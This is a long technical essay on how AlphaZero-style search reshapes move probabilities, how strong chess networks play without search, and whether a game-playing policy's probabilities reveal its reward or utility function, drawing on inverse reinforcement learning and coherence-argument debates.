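To solve the problem, one looks for the point where shifting a little probability from one move to another no longer helps. At that point, the benefit of extra probability is the same for every move. For move *a* the benefit is Q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a). Calling the common level α and rearranging gives

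y(a) = λ · p(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the one number, larger than every Q(a), that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The link to the search lies in the quantity Q(a) + λ · p(a) / y(a). If y(a) is the share of simulations that the search has spent on *a*, counting one extra visit per move, this quantity is exactly the sum of average value and exploration bonus that AlphaZero uses to pick its next simulation. The search always simulates the move with the highest sum, which raises that move's visit count and so lowers its bonus. Over many simulations this tends to level the sums out among the moves, and level sums are the condition for the solution. (In the earlier example with 60, 32 and 9 visits, the sums for the two leading moves were already 0.594 and 0.591.)

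The same comparison fixes λ:

λ = c · √N / (N + k)

where *N* is the number of simulations, *k* the number of legal moves and *c* the exploration constant. For an empty Go board with *k* = 362, counting the pass, the 2016 constant *c* = 5 and 1,600 simulations give λ ≈ 0.10. A hundred times as many simulations bring it down to about 0.012. With a longer search, the new policy depends more on the values and less on the old policy.

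### A worked example, forwards and backwards

In an example with three moves, λ = 0.1 and values on AlphaGo's scale from −1 to +1, solving numerically gives α ≈ 0.635. The formula then gives the new probabilities.

| Move | Old probability p | Value Q | α − Q | New probability y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.235 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.035 | 0.57 |

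Move C goes from least likely to most likely, and the expected value of a move drawn from the policy rises from 0.47 to about 0.535. Moves A and B end up almost equally likely, although B is better, because A started with a higher probability.

Someone who knows both policies and λ can run this backwards. Rearranging the solution gives Q(a) = α − λ · p(a) / y(a), and α cancels when one subtracts one move from another:

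Q(C) − Q(A) = λ · [ p(A)/y(A) − p(C)/y(C) ] = 0.1 × (2.35 − 0.35) = 0.20

That is the correct difference, and the same calculation puts B ahead of A by 0.10. Without α, we can't recover the absolute level of the values. If λ is also unknown, we can't recover their scale either, so we know the values only up to a positive factor and an added constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem determines a utility function only to the same extent.

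The new policy alone isn't enough to work out how far one move is ahead of another. If an observer sees probabilities of 0.21, 0.22 and 0.57 for A, B and C, and wrongly assumes that the old policy gave each move one third, the same formula would put C ahead of A by only about 0.10, and B ahead of A by less than 0.01. The observer needs to know how much the search changed each move's probability, because the final probability also depends on the starting one.

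In practice the recovered differences would be rough. Visit counts are whole numbers, so they can't match the exact solution. Grill and colleagues show that if the solution stayed fixed while the visits accumulated, no move's share would be off by more than (*k* − 1)/(*k* + *N*). That is 0.02 for three moves and 100 simulations, but 0.18 for an empty Go board and 1,600, which is a weak guarantee for a single move. Counts also lag behind values, so a move that starts to look good late in a search needs many more simulations before its visits reflect that. And in the implementation Grill and colleagues describe, the program rescales the values in each tree to run from 0 to 1 before using them, so a recovered gap of 0.2 in one position may not mean the same as 0.2 in another.

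Grill and colleagues compared training a network on the counts with training it on the exact solution. They used a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The exact solution was a clearly better training target with five simulations per step, but made no noticeable difference with fifty. Such a game has at most 18 actions, so fifty simulations come to about three per action. AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations come to about four per legal move on an empty board, so its counts may also have been nearly as good a training target as the exact solution.

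With very few simulations, copying the search can make the policy worse. Suppose a search with two simulations tries A once and B once. A network trained to match the visit counts would play each half the time and never play C. The expected value of that policy is 0.45, below the original policy's 0.47. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* introduced Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant that changes how the search picks moves at the root. It adds a random number to the logarithm of each move's probability and keeps the moves with the highest totals, which is equivalent to sampling several different moves from the policy. The search then compares only these moves.

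Gumbel AlphaZero also changes its network's training target from visit counts to each move's old probability multiplied by an exponential function of the move's value. Swapping the two policies in the penalty of Grill and colleagues' objective gives a similar formula, with a solution proportional to p(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The three moves would then have probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Taking logarithms recovers the value differences from this version too, but again only if both policies are known.

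### What is left when training converges

After each search, training moves the network toward the new policy, which then serves as the old policy for the next search. Suppose this continues until nothing changes, so that the search returns the same probabilities it was given. Putting y(a) = p(a) into the solution and cancelling gives

Q(a) = α − λ

The right-hand side is the same for every move, so at such a fixed point all moves with nonzero probability have the same value. The exponential version gives the same result, because a factor that differed between these moves would change their probabilities.

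Here is how the example gets there if the values stay fixed and the network copies each solution perfectly:

| Round | A (value 0.4) | B (value 0.5) | C (value 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.212 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.904 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.955 |

Once C has nearly all the probability, a move whose value is Δ below C's has its probability multiplied by about λ/(λ + Δ) each round. This factor is one half for B and one third for A. An observer could still calculate the value gaps from how the probabilities change between any two rounds. In the limit, C has all the probability, and it would also have all of it if it were better by 0.001 instead of 0.1, so a converged policy shows which moves are best but not by how much.

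AlphaGo Zero's actual training still preserves some information about the gaps in value between moves. During self-play, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues mixed random noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of one quarter, to make the search try unlikely moves. If the noise is spread evenly over the three moves, the policy in the example settles at about 0.04, 0.08 and 0.88 instead of 0, 0 and 1. Someone who knew λ and the noise could calculate the values from that policy alone. With 250 legal moves, though, a move worse by 0.1 would settle at about a tenth of a percent, or one or two visits out of 1,600. A network is unlikely to learn such small differences precisely.

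The network copies a ranking of moves, blurred by its earlier preferences, and the better the training works, the less the ranking shows about the size of the differences between moves. The numbers behind the ranking are also evaluations of particular moves, not utilities of outcomes. So "the policy encodes the utility" is too strong if it means that the policy contains the numerical utilities. The pattern of a policy's choices across many positions could still be evidence about its objective, and methods for inferring a reward from behavior use this kind of evidence.

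A chess example shows how a policy can split its probability between moves of equal value. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) studies a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. The network's policy output was trained on search visit counts, as AlphaGo Zero's was. In one rook-and-knight endgame with 24 legal moves, only one move gives checkmate. The network gives that move 68.7%, but it also gives 26.6% to a check that doesn't mate. A win in five moves earns the same reward as a win now, so if the check keeps the win in hand, the two moves have the same value and the objective doesn't distinguish between them. The split would be puzzling if it measured how strongly the network favors winning, since the value output predicts the result with near certainty.

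### How strong the raw network is in Go

If a network reached the fixed point in every position, search would return the policy unchanged and add nothing to its play. The difference in strength between the network alone and the full program therefore shows how far the network was from that point.

AlphaGo Zero's raw network, playing without search, was much weaker than the full program. In the tournament that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran with five seconds per move, the fully trained program had an Elo rating of 5185 and its raw network 3055. Taken literally, this gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000, though Elo ratings are unreliable across so wide a gap. Still, the raw network came within 89 points of the version of AlphaGo that used search to beat the professional Fan Hui, which rated 3144 on the same scale.

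Branwen's cache claim predicts the second comparison better than the first. The network learned much of what earlier programs needed a search to find. But it isn't a low-compute substitute for its own search, because the search it is trained to copy improves whenever the network does.

More training can make up for less search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones found that for every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could use about fifteen times less compute during play and stay equally strong, down to a minimum of a single evaluation. If that rate held for Go with a network of the same size, doing without a search of 1,600 simulations would take about 530 times as much training. That is a large assumption, and Hex on the small boards Jones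 used is a much easier game than Go. The result also compares agents of equal strength, so the longer-trained network might still play better with a search of its own.

### Chess without search

Most of the later evidence comes from chess. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion training examples. The network has 270 million parameters. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and chooses the one with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

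The program estimates the chance of winning for each possible move and compares the estimates, so it explicitly maximizes a score one move ahead. It therefore isn't quite a raw policy network, although people often describe it as playing without search. Its network has learned to approximate Stockfish's evaluations, but the program still chooses a move by comparing them.

Its failures fit that description. The network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. When it is winning by a lot, many moves have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, and the program may play one after another without finishing the game. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when the best five all had estimates above 99%. People usually resign in such positions while engines play on, which probably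 contributes to the program's much lower rating of 2299 against other engines.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, came closer to testing the cache claim, because they copied a search directly. They trained a 191-million-parameter network on games that Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with 600 positions searched per move, keeping only games from after Leela's strength levelled off. They then tested two players that used this network. One made the policy's preferred move. The other used the network's value output to evaluate the position after each legal move and chose the move that led to the best one. They also tested an older Leela network and Ruoss and colleagues' program, whose rating they fixed at 2299 to set the scale.

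| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Billions of operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, policy | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, value one move ahead | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Ruoss and colleagues, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela network, policy | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |
| Older Leela network, value one move ahead | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |

The ratings have margins of error of 36 to 40 points. Chessformer's policy beats the 2024 program with less than a fiftieth of the computation, so copying visit counts can produce a very good player. But looking one move ahead with the value output adds 92 points to Chessformer's rating and 72 to the older network's. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (Ye et al., 2025) had already noted that, since AlphaZero, even a search one move deep had chosen better moves than policy networks did. The value output evidently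 contains something useful that the policy output doesn't use.

Monroe and colleagues also found that networks ended up about equally strong even when the games they trained on were played by networks of quite different designs. This suggests that the quality of the search matters more than the network inside it. The result gives Branwen some support, since a cache should depend mainly on the answers that went into it.

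None of these players is near the strength of a full engine. On the Computer Chess Rating Lists of 19 April 2026, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela with its search 3444. These ratings come from a different pool of opponents, so they can't be compared directly with 2374. Claims that such networks play at grandmaster level also call for caution. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leela network won all five games against a person rated above 2100. Miłosz and colleagues point out that this is the only reported result against a person outside online blitz. They prefer to say "master", and note that nobody has tested these networks in games with long thinking times.

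### Which answers the network loses

Forced checkmates give a cleaner measure than ratings because we know the right answer and can count how many moves deep it is. Miłosz and colleagues tested the raw Leela network on puzzles in which the player to move can force mate in one to five moves. They counted a puzzle as solved only if every move the network played kept the forced mate.

| Mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
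|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. A correct first move turns a mate in five into a mate in four. If the network solves these as often as other mates in four, it must find the first move about 75% of the time (58.0/77.2). The same estimate gives 83% for the first move of a mate in four, 94% for a mate in three and 99% for a mate in two. These figures are rough because the puzzles differ in other ways, but they suggest that the network is less reliable when the reason for a move lies further ahead. They don't show whether it solves the deep ones by some kind of look-ahead within the single pass.

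On a set of 100,000 puzzles, Miłosz and colleagues found 6,840 positions where the network chose incorrectly, and in 71% of these the solution was its second choice. One would expect this from training on visit counts, which show how much a search explored each move. A search can rank the winning move second at first and still find it by examining both moves, but a network without search plays its first choice. Miłosz and colleagues therefore call visit counts "only a noisy proxy" for the move that wins most often in play without search.

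They tried to correct this by training the network further on the results of games it played against itself without search. The best version gained 16.6 Elo points, give or take 8.3, though they warn that choosing the best of many versions makes the gain look larger than it is. Its puzzle score rose by about one percentage point. The training lasted only 2,000 steps, so it may not show how much could be gained. It corrected some positions where the original network still considered the solution, but none of the 390 wrong positions where that network had given the solution a probability below 5%.

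High puzzle scores didn't guarantee strong play either. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the same network directly on puzzle solutions, it solved 96.8% of new puzzles, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points.

To keep the network from dropping good alternatives, the best version used a penalty for departing from the original policy, with the same form as the one in Grill and colleagues' objective. Without any penalty, the network's play narrowed drastically. From the starting position, it takes about 22,000 four-move sequences (two moves by each side) to cover 95% of the original network's probability. After training on game results with no penalty, a single sequence had 99.9%. When each network played its preferred move, the narrowed one was about as strong as the original, within ten Elo points, but only the original, which had copied a search, still showed which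 other moves were worth considering.

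## Can the objective be read back from a policy?

In a forum discussion of what AI systems care about, one participant argued that a Go program trained by reinforcement might not have a utility function that is only about winning. An observer could look for a utility function that the program's recorded moves maximize, but it would probably not be "win every game of Go you start playing", and it would depend on details of the algorithm and the training. The participant thought this was because the program is an "adaptation executor" and not a utility maximizer. The phrase comes from evolutionary psychology, where it describes animals that carry out habits which helped their ancestors reproduce, without working out what would leave the most descendants today.

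The participant is right about a literal fit, which treats every move as the best one for the network's utility function. AlphaGo Zero's raw network loses almost every game to the full program, so some of its moves must throw away winning chances. Under a literal fit, the objective therefore can't be winning and has to be something odder, perhaps winning plus a preference for certain local shapes. An observer who allows for mistakes can still treat winning as the objective and count those moves as errors. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what a record of moves can establish and what the observer has to assume.

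### Rewards that fit every policy

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from observed behavior. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed two uses for it: teaching a machine from an expert's example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimizing. They assumed that the observed behavior is optimal and worked out the set of all reward functions that would make it optimal.

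The set of rewards under which a policy is optimal always includes a reward of zero for everything. Under that reward, every move in every position has the same value, so every policy is optimal, including AlphaGo's and one that passes on every turn. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions silly, but the assumption of optimal behavior doesn't exclude them.

Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit: pick the one that best separates the observed policy from other policies. This rules out the zero reward, but it is a heuristic, and it could mislead in Go. A position often has several winning moves, and a reward for winning doesn't separate them. A reward of 1 for whichever move the program chooses and 0 for any other separates them at every turn, but it only restates the program's habits.

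### Moving the reward around within a game

Even a sensible reward has many equivalents. A training process can give rewards at any point in a game, and the agent's objective is the total. Programmers sometimes add rewards along the way to speed up learning, which they call shaping. It can backfire, since a program that earns points for captures may learn to capture stones and lose. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a kind of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each position. When action *a* leads from position *s* to position *s′*, add

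F(s, a, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. For a Go program that doesn't discount, γ is 1, and the potential of a finished game is 0.

Suppose a player can either capture some stones or connect two groups, and the game ends one move later. This example leaves out the opponent's replies. The starting position has a potential of 0, the position after the capture has a potential of 5, and the position after the connection has a potential of 2.

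| Line of play | Original rewards | Total | Shaped rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture, then the only move left, which loses | 0, −1 | −1 | +5, −6 | −1 |
| Connect, then a careless move, which loses | 0, −1 | −1 | +2, −3 | −1 |
| Connect, then a careful move, which wins | 0, +1 | +1 | +2, −1 | +1 |

The shaped rewards look like a prize for capturing and a fine for the winning move. But the totals are the same, so the best line is still to connect and then play carefully. This works for any potential, because each position's number goes in on one step and comes out on the next:

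[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [0 − Φ(s_last)] = −Φ(s₀)

Every game that starts from s₀ has its total shifted by the same amount.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace similar transformations back to work by Porteus in 1975. They also describe a partial converse that Ng, Harada and Russell proved. An added reward must have this form if it has to preserve the optimal policies whatever the rules of the environment. In a particular game, other changes may preserve them too.

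For AlphaGo's utility function, this ambiguity matters less than it seems to. A utility function over complete games scores each game's total reward, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem already allows a constant shift in those totals. An observer still can't recover when in the game the reward arrives.

The timing does matter if the rules change. If the game in the table ended after one move, and that move kept its reward, the two moves would be equally good under the original rewards, but the capture would be better under the shaped ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes more generally that a recovered reward carries over to new rules only if the observer has identified it up to a constant.

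### What the probabilities add

A policy that gives every move a probability tells an observer more than which move is best, provided that the observer knows how the probabilities depend on the values. The usual assumption is

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a)/T ) / Σ exp( Q(s,b)/T )

where the sum runs over all legal moves *b* and *T* is a temperature, which again concentrates the choice on the best move as it falls. This rule is optimal for an agent that earns its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, an arrangement known as entropy regularization, with Q counting the future bonuses as well. Taking logarithms gives

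T · log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), with V(s) = T · log Σ exp( Q(s,b)/T )

V(s) belongs to the position and is the same for every move in it, so it cancels when one compares two moves:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = T · [ log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) ]

If T is 0.1 and a policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first move is better than the second by 0.1 × log 2, about 0.07, and better than the third by 0.1 × log 6, about 0.18. A policy that always plays the best move doesn't reveal the size of these differences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this contrast and adds that other rules for spreading probability across moves also reveal the differences but lead to different rewards.

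So the observer needs the right rule for converting probabilities into values. In the earlier example, a search with λ = 0.1 gave moves A and C probabilities of 0.21 and 0.57, and C's value was 0.20 higher than A's. An observer who applied the exponential rule with a temperature of 0.1 would infer a difference of only 0.10.

Differences in value within a position still don't determine the reward. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so

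r(s,a) = T · log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ · E[ V(s′) ]

The probabilities determine the first term but not V. An observer can choose any value of V for each unfinished position and calculate a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. Two such rewards differ by a shaping term. In the table above, a player who follows the exponential rule with T = 1 behaves the same under both the original and the shaped rewards, connecting 89% of the time and then playing the careful move 88% of the time, so even the frequency of mistakes is the same.

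Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r(s,a) = T · log π(a|s), which gives higher reward to moves the policy is more likely to make. This reward is an exact solution to the problem, and it describes the same adaptation executor as before.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the rewards that lead to a given policy of this kind. They also found that the reward is determined up to a constant if the observer sees the policies it produces under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. For a Go player, a second environment could be an opponent with different habits. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when a second environment doesn't help. This happens if the original reward can be shaped into the same new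 reward in both environments, using a different potential in each. Both rewards then fit everything the observer has seen.

These results assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. With a finite number of games, the observer can only estimate the move probabilities, and errors in those estimates carry over to the inferred reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose one of the equivalent rewards, then bounds the error in estimating it.

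How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for checking whether every change to a reward that would leave the data the same would also leave the intended use unaffected. If so, the ambiguity is harmless for that use. For example, shaping does not affect predictions of play under the same rules.

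Researchers have applied the same mathematics to language models, which give a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argued in *Your Language Model Is Secretly a Q-Function* (2024) that the token scores of a model fine-tuned on human preferences can serve as Q values. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), derived a reward from the scores of models trained to predict text. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so over a complete answer the V terms cancel, apart from the one for the prompt. Under the exponential rule, the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt therefore give the difference in their total rewards, up to the temperature. (For a fine-tuned model, one first divides by the probabilities from before the fine-tuning.)

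### Situations the policy never meets

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result about shaping to problems with infinitely many states, and notes that the reward can also take any value in situations that never occur under the observed policy.

A forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, makes a related argument without the mathematics. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" if we consider only legal chess moves, but few would still look that way if we also considered actions outside the game. The post points out that a chess program doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes, seek out extra games, or react when the opponent makes an illegal move. In the post's view, a system has a goal only if its utility function has a simple description, and "winning" is no longer a good description once such actions count.

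A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals, but are safe because they can only output chess moves, a set small enough for people to check in advance. A record of legal moves can't settle this disagreement, because both descriptions predict the same moves.

### Half a point for certain

Which finished games a program prefers is a separate matter from when its reward arrives, and here a single choice can rule something out. Suppose AlphaGo can play move A, which wins by half a point for certain, or move B, which wins by 30 points with probability 0.9 and loses by 10 otherwise. (These are round numbers. With White's extra 7.5 points, real margins always end in a half.) The expected margin of B is

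0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 10 = 26

against 0.5 for A. If the program plays A, it isn't maximizing its expected margin.

Its utility might still depend on the margin, though. On a scale where losing by 10 is worth 0 and winning by 30 is worth 1, B is worth 0.9, so the choice of A implies that a half-point win is worth at least 0.9. That win is worth 1 if only winning counts, and 10.5/40, or about 0.26, if utility rises linearly with the margin. Functions such as m/(|m| + k) fall between these two cases. They always increase with the margin *m* but level off, and they do so sooner when *k* is smaller.

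| Utility of a margin m | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.5 | 26 | B |
| +1 for a win, −1 for a loss | 1 | 0.80 | A |
| m/(\|m\| + 1) | 0.33 | 0.78 | B |
| m/(\|m\| + 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.80 | A |

The last function assigns a higher value to a bigger win than to a smaller one, yet A still has the higher expected utility. Other seemingly safe choices like this one can narrow the range further. If B won 99% of the time and the program still chose A, a half-point win would have to be worth at least 0.99. But a function that levels off quickly enough will fit any number of such choices.

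A choice between two certain wins, one by half a point and one by 30, can help show whether a program's objective includes the margin, since only then does it have a reason to prefer the larger win. AlphaGo's habit of giving away points in won endgames is evidence of this kind. With even a slight preference for margin, it would have kept the points, as long as its search could tell that it would win whether or not it kept them.

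That condition matters because a program acts on its own estimates. If AlphaGo mistakenly gave B a 20% chance of winning, B's estimated margin would be 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 = −2, and a program that maximized margin using the same estimate would also play A. It would do so whenever it put B's chance below about 26%. So to infer a program's objective, an observer needs to know its estimates and how competently it acts on them.

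### A player who wants to lose and fails

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) showed how much inferring a reward from a policy depends on assuming that the agent is competent. The paper is about people, whose planning is systematically biased. It defines a "planner" as a function *p* that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. An observer who knows the policy π completely looks for a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π.

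With no limit on the planner, every reward fits, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. Most people would reject that explanation as contrived and look for a simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and argue that preferring simpler pairs doesn't solve the problem:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
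2. Some useless pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One is the planner that always returns π, together with a reward of zero. Another is a planner that takes the largest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for the action π would take and 0 for anything else.
3. Every pair has an opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), the same policy, and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.
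4. A pair that matches our ordinary judgments about someone's biases has to record how strong each bias is and when it applies. Those judgments vary between cultures, and even between occasions for one person, so they contain information that isn't in the policy. The sensible pair is therefore probably more complex than the useless ones.

Mindermann and Armstrong present the fourth step as a conjecture. The first three steps rest on proofs, which assume a programming language that can express operations like negation briefly. Some such condition is necessary because one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest description of all.

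For AlphaGo, the opposite pair is a player who wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. In the half-point example, this player scores a loss as +1 and a win as −1. Move A is then worth −1 and move B −0.8, so the player picks A, as would a competent player who wants to win. Both explanations predict the same move in every position against every opponent, so watching the program in more environments doesn't help here, though it can resolve the ambiguity from shaping.

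The adaptation executor also fits this scheme. It can fairly be described as a planner that returns the same habits whatever the reward, and by the second step, this description is among the simplest explanations available.

### Replies to the argument

A critic on LessWrong replied that the same argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics, where it is plainly useful. Physicists explain the world by laws together with initial conditions, and one could invert parts of both so that the changes cancel, just as the two minus signs do.

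One answer in the discussion was that physics divides naturally into laws and initial conditions, while behavior has no equally natural division into preferences and rationality. That answer rests on intuitions the two sides didn't share. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, gives a better one. If two theories of gravity make identical predictions, a physicist can use either with no practical difference. Two opposite sets of preferences can also make identical predictions, but somebody who wants to *satisfy* the preferences has to choose between them, and choosing wrongly means doing the opposite of what the agent wants.

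This answer also limits where the argument applies. The sign matters when we want to say what AlphaGo is trying to do, but we can predict its next move with either description.

Another participant doubted the framing, and would be astonished if people's behavior were driven by trying to maximize some reward in their heads. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly treats "this agent has preferences" as an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world. The interpretation feels like a fact because people interpret each other in much the same way. Mindermann and Armstrong call the shared beliefs behind it "normative assumptions". These are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and nobody can derive them from behavior alone.

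AlphaGo's designers can read its code as well as watch it play. The search favors moves with higher average scores, and the programmers scored a win as +1. But they could have reversed the sign of every score and had the search favor the lowest, and the program would have played the same moves. Nobody would then say that it was seeking high scores and always failing to get them, because we assume that a program prefers whatever its selection step favors. That assumption is also normative, though hardly controversial. It is less useful for the raw network, whose code selects the most probable move without scoring any outcome.

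### When the policy does reveal the reward

"The policy models the reward" can be true, but only if the observer already knows a good deal, starting with the rule that connects values to probabilities, including its temperature. For AlphaGo Zero's policy output, that means knowing the search settings and the policy from before the search. For the human-move network of 2016, there may be no such rule, because its probabilities combine the habits of many amateurs. A 30% probability for a move could mean that three in ten players always choose it.

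The observer also has to assume that more probable moves are better and that mistakes are random. Mindermann and Armstrong note that the standard method, which relies on the exponential rule, gives wrong results when mistakes are repeated. Suppose a network wrongly gives the losing move in a fight a probability of 0.9 and the winning move 0.1. Under that rule, the losing move's inferred value is higher by T · log 9, or about 2.2 times the temperature, and an observer would conclude that the network prefers to lose that fight.

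Finally, the observer has to restrict what the reward can depend on. If it depends only on who won, shaping and preferences about margin are both excluded. But with only two outcomes, the moves can show only whether the program prefers winning to losing, so the observer has already assumed most of the answer. If the reward may depend on the final score, the observer has more to learn, and choices like the one between A and B can help. AlphaGo's careless endgames suggest that the margin counts for little or nothing, but the full program chose those moves using search, so a raw network would need a separate test.

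## Does every policy have a utility function?

An observer can find a utility function that fits any policy, even a Go program that picks its moves at random. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in 2018 in reply to a common argument that a very capable AI system will look like it maximizes expected utility, and will therefore pursue some goal. Shah accepted the first claim but denied that the second follows from it. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez summarizes Shah's reasoning: any behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed. Fernandez thinks this argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between maximizing a utility function and being goal-directed.

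If Shah is right, the claim that AlphaGo's policy has a utility function is true but nearly uninformative, because every other program that outputs legal moves has one too.

### A utility function for random play

Take a program that numbers the legal moves in each position and picks one with a random number generator. Most such generators are deterministic, and produce the same sequence whenever they start from the same seed. So for every record *h* of a game so far, there is exactly one move, π(h), that the program will make next. Now define a utility function over complete games:

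U(game) = 1 if the player makes the move π(h) at every one of its turns, and 0 otherwise

The random program scores 1 against any opponent, and no player can score more, so it maximizes expected utility exactly. If AlphaGo played in its place, AlphaGo would score 0 once it made a different move. With about 250 legal moves per position and 75 turns per player, a second random program with a different seed would score 1 about once in 10^180 games.

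| What happens in the game | U | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The player makes all of the random program's moves and loses | 1 | −1 |
| The player makes all of the random program's moves and wins | 1 | +1 |
| The player departs from them once and wins | 0 | +1 |

Shah's version gives one point for each move that matches the policy, rather than one per game. A researcher who had helped publish the construction earlier pointed out that Go games differ in length, so a player could depart from the policy once, reach a longer game and collect more points there. Scoring the game as a whole avoids this problem.

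The construction needs a further change if the program uses true randomness, because the program could then make different moves in the same position. If U counts any move the program might make as a match, every game AlphaGo plays scores 1, so AlphaGo still maximizes U. If the history also records the random outcomes, U can be 1 when each move is the one the program would make given that outcome, and the construction works as before.

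### Sure losses

The argument Shah was answering relies on coherence arguments, which try to show that an agent without a consistent utility function will do badly by its own standards. Suppose a collector owns Go board A and would pay a dollar to exchange it for board B, another dollar to exchange B for C, and a third to exchange C for A. After all three exchanges, the collector has the original board and three dollars less. Similar traps exist for people whose probabilities or choices between gambles are inconsistent.

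But this counts as a loss only if the outcomes are boards and dollars. If the collector enjoys trading boards in a circle, the three dollars were well spent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that any history of behavior is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The collector's preferences may not even be circular, since board A on Monday and board A on Tuesday needn't count as the same option.

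If utility is defined over whole histories, we can't predict anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it is coherent. Shah's example is a robot that twitches forever, which is coherent but has no apparent goal. A commenter on his post called this kind of function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

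Shah made an exception for programs that contain an explicit utility function and maximize its expected value. He would expect such programs to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. AlphaGo's rule for scoring a finished game is about as simple as such a function can be, so his argument is a problem mainly for claims about the raw network.

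### Choosing what counts as an outcome

The obvious reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. In Go there are several natural choices, and each coarser one forces the utility function to treat more games alike:

| Utility may depend on | Games it must value equally |
|---|---|
| The complete record of moves | None |
| The final board | Games that reach the same final board by different moves |
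| The final score | Games with the same winner and margin |
| Who won | All wins, and all losses |

With the last choice, a policy can fail to have a utility function. Suppose a player knows the true winning chances and chooses like this:

| Position | Chosen move wins | Rejected move wins |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 70% |

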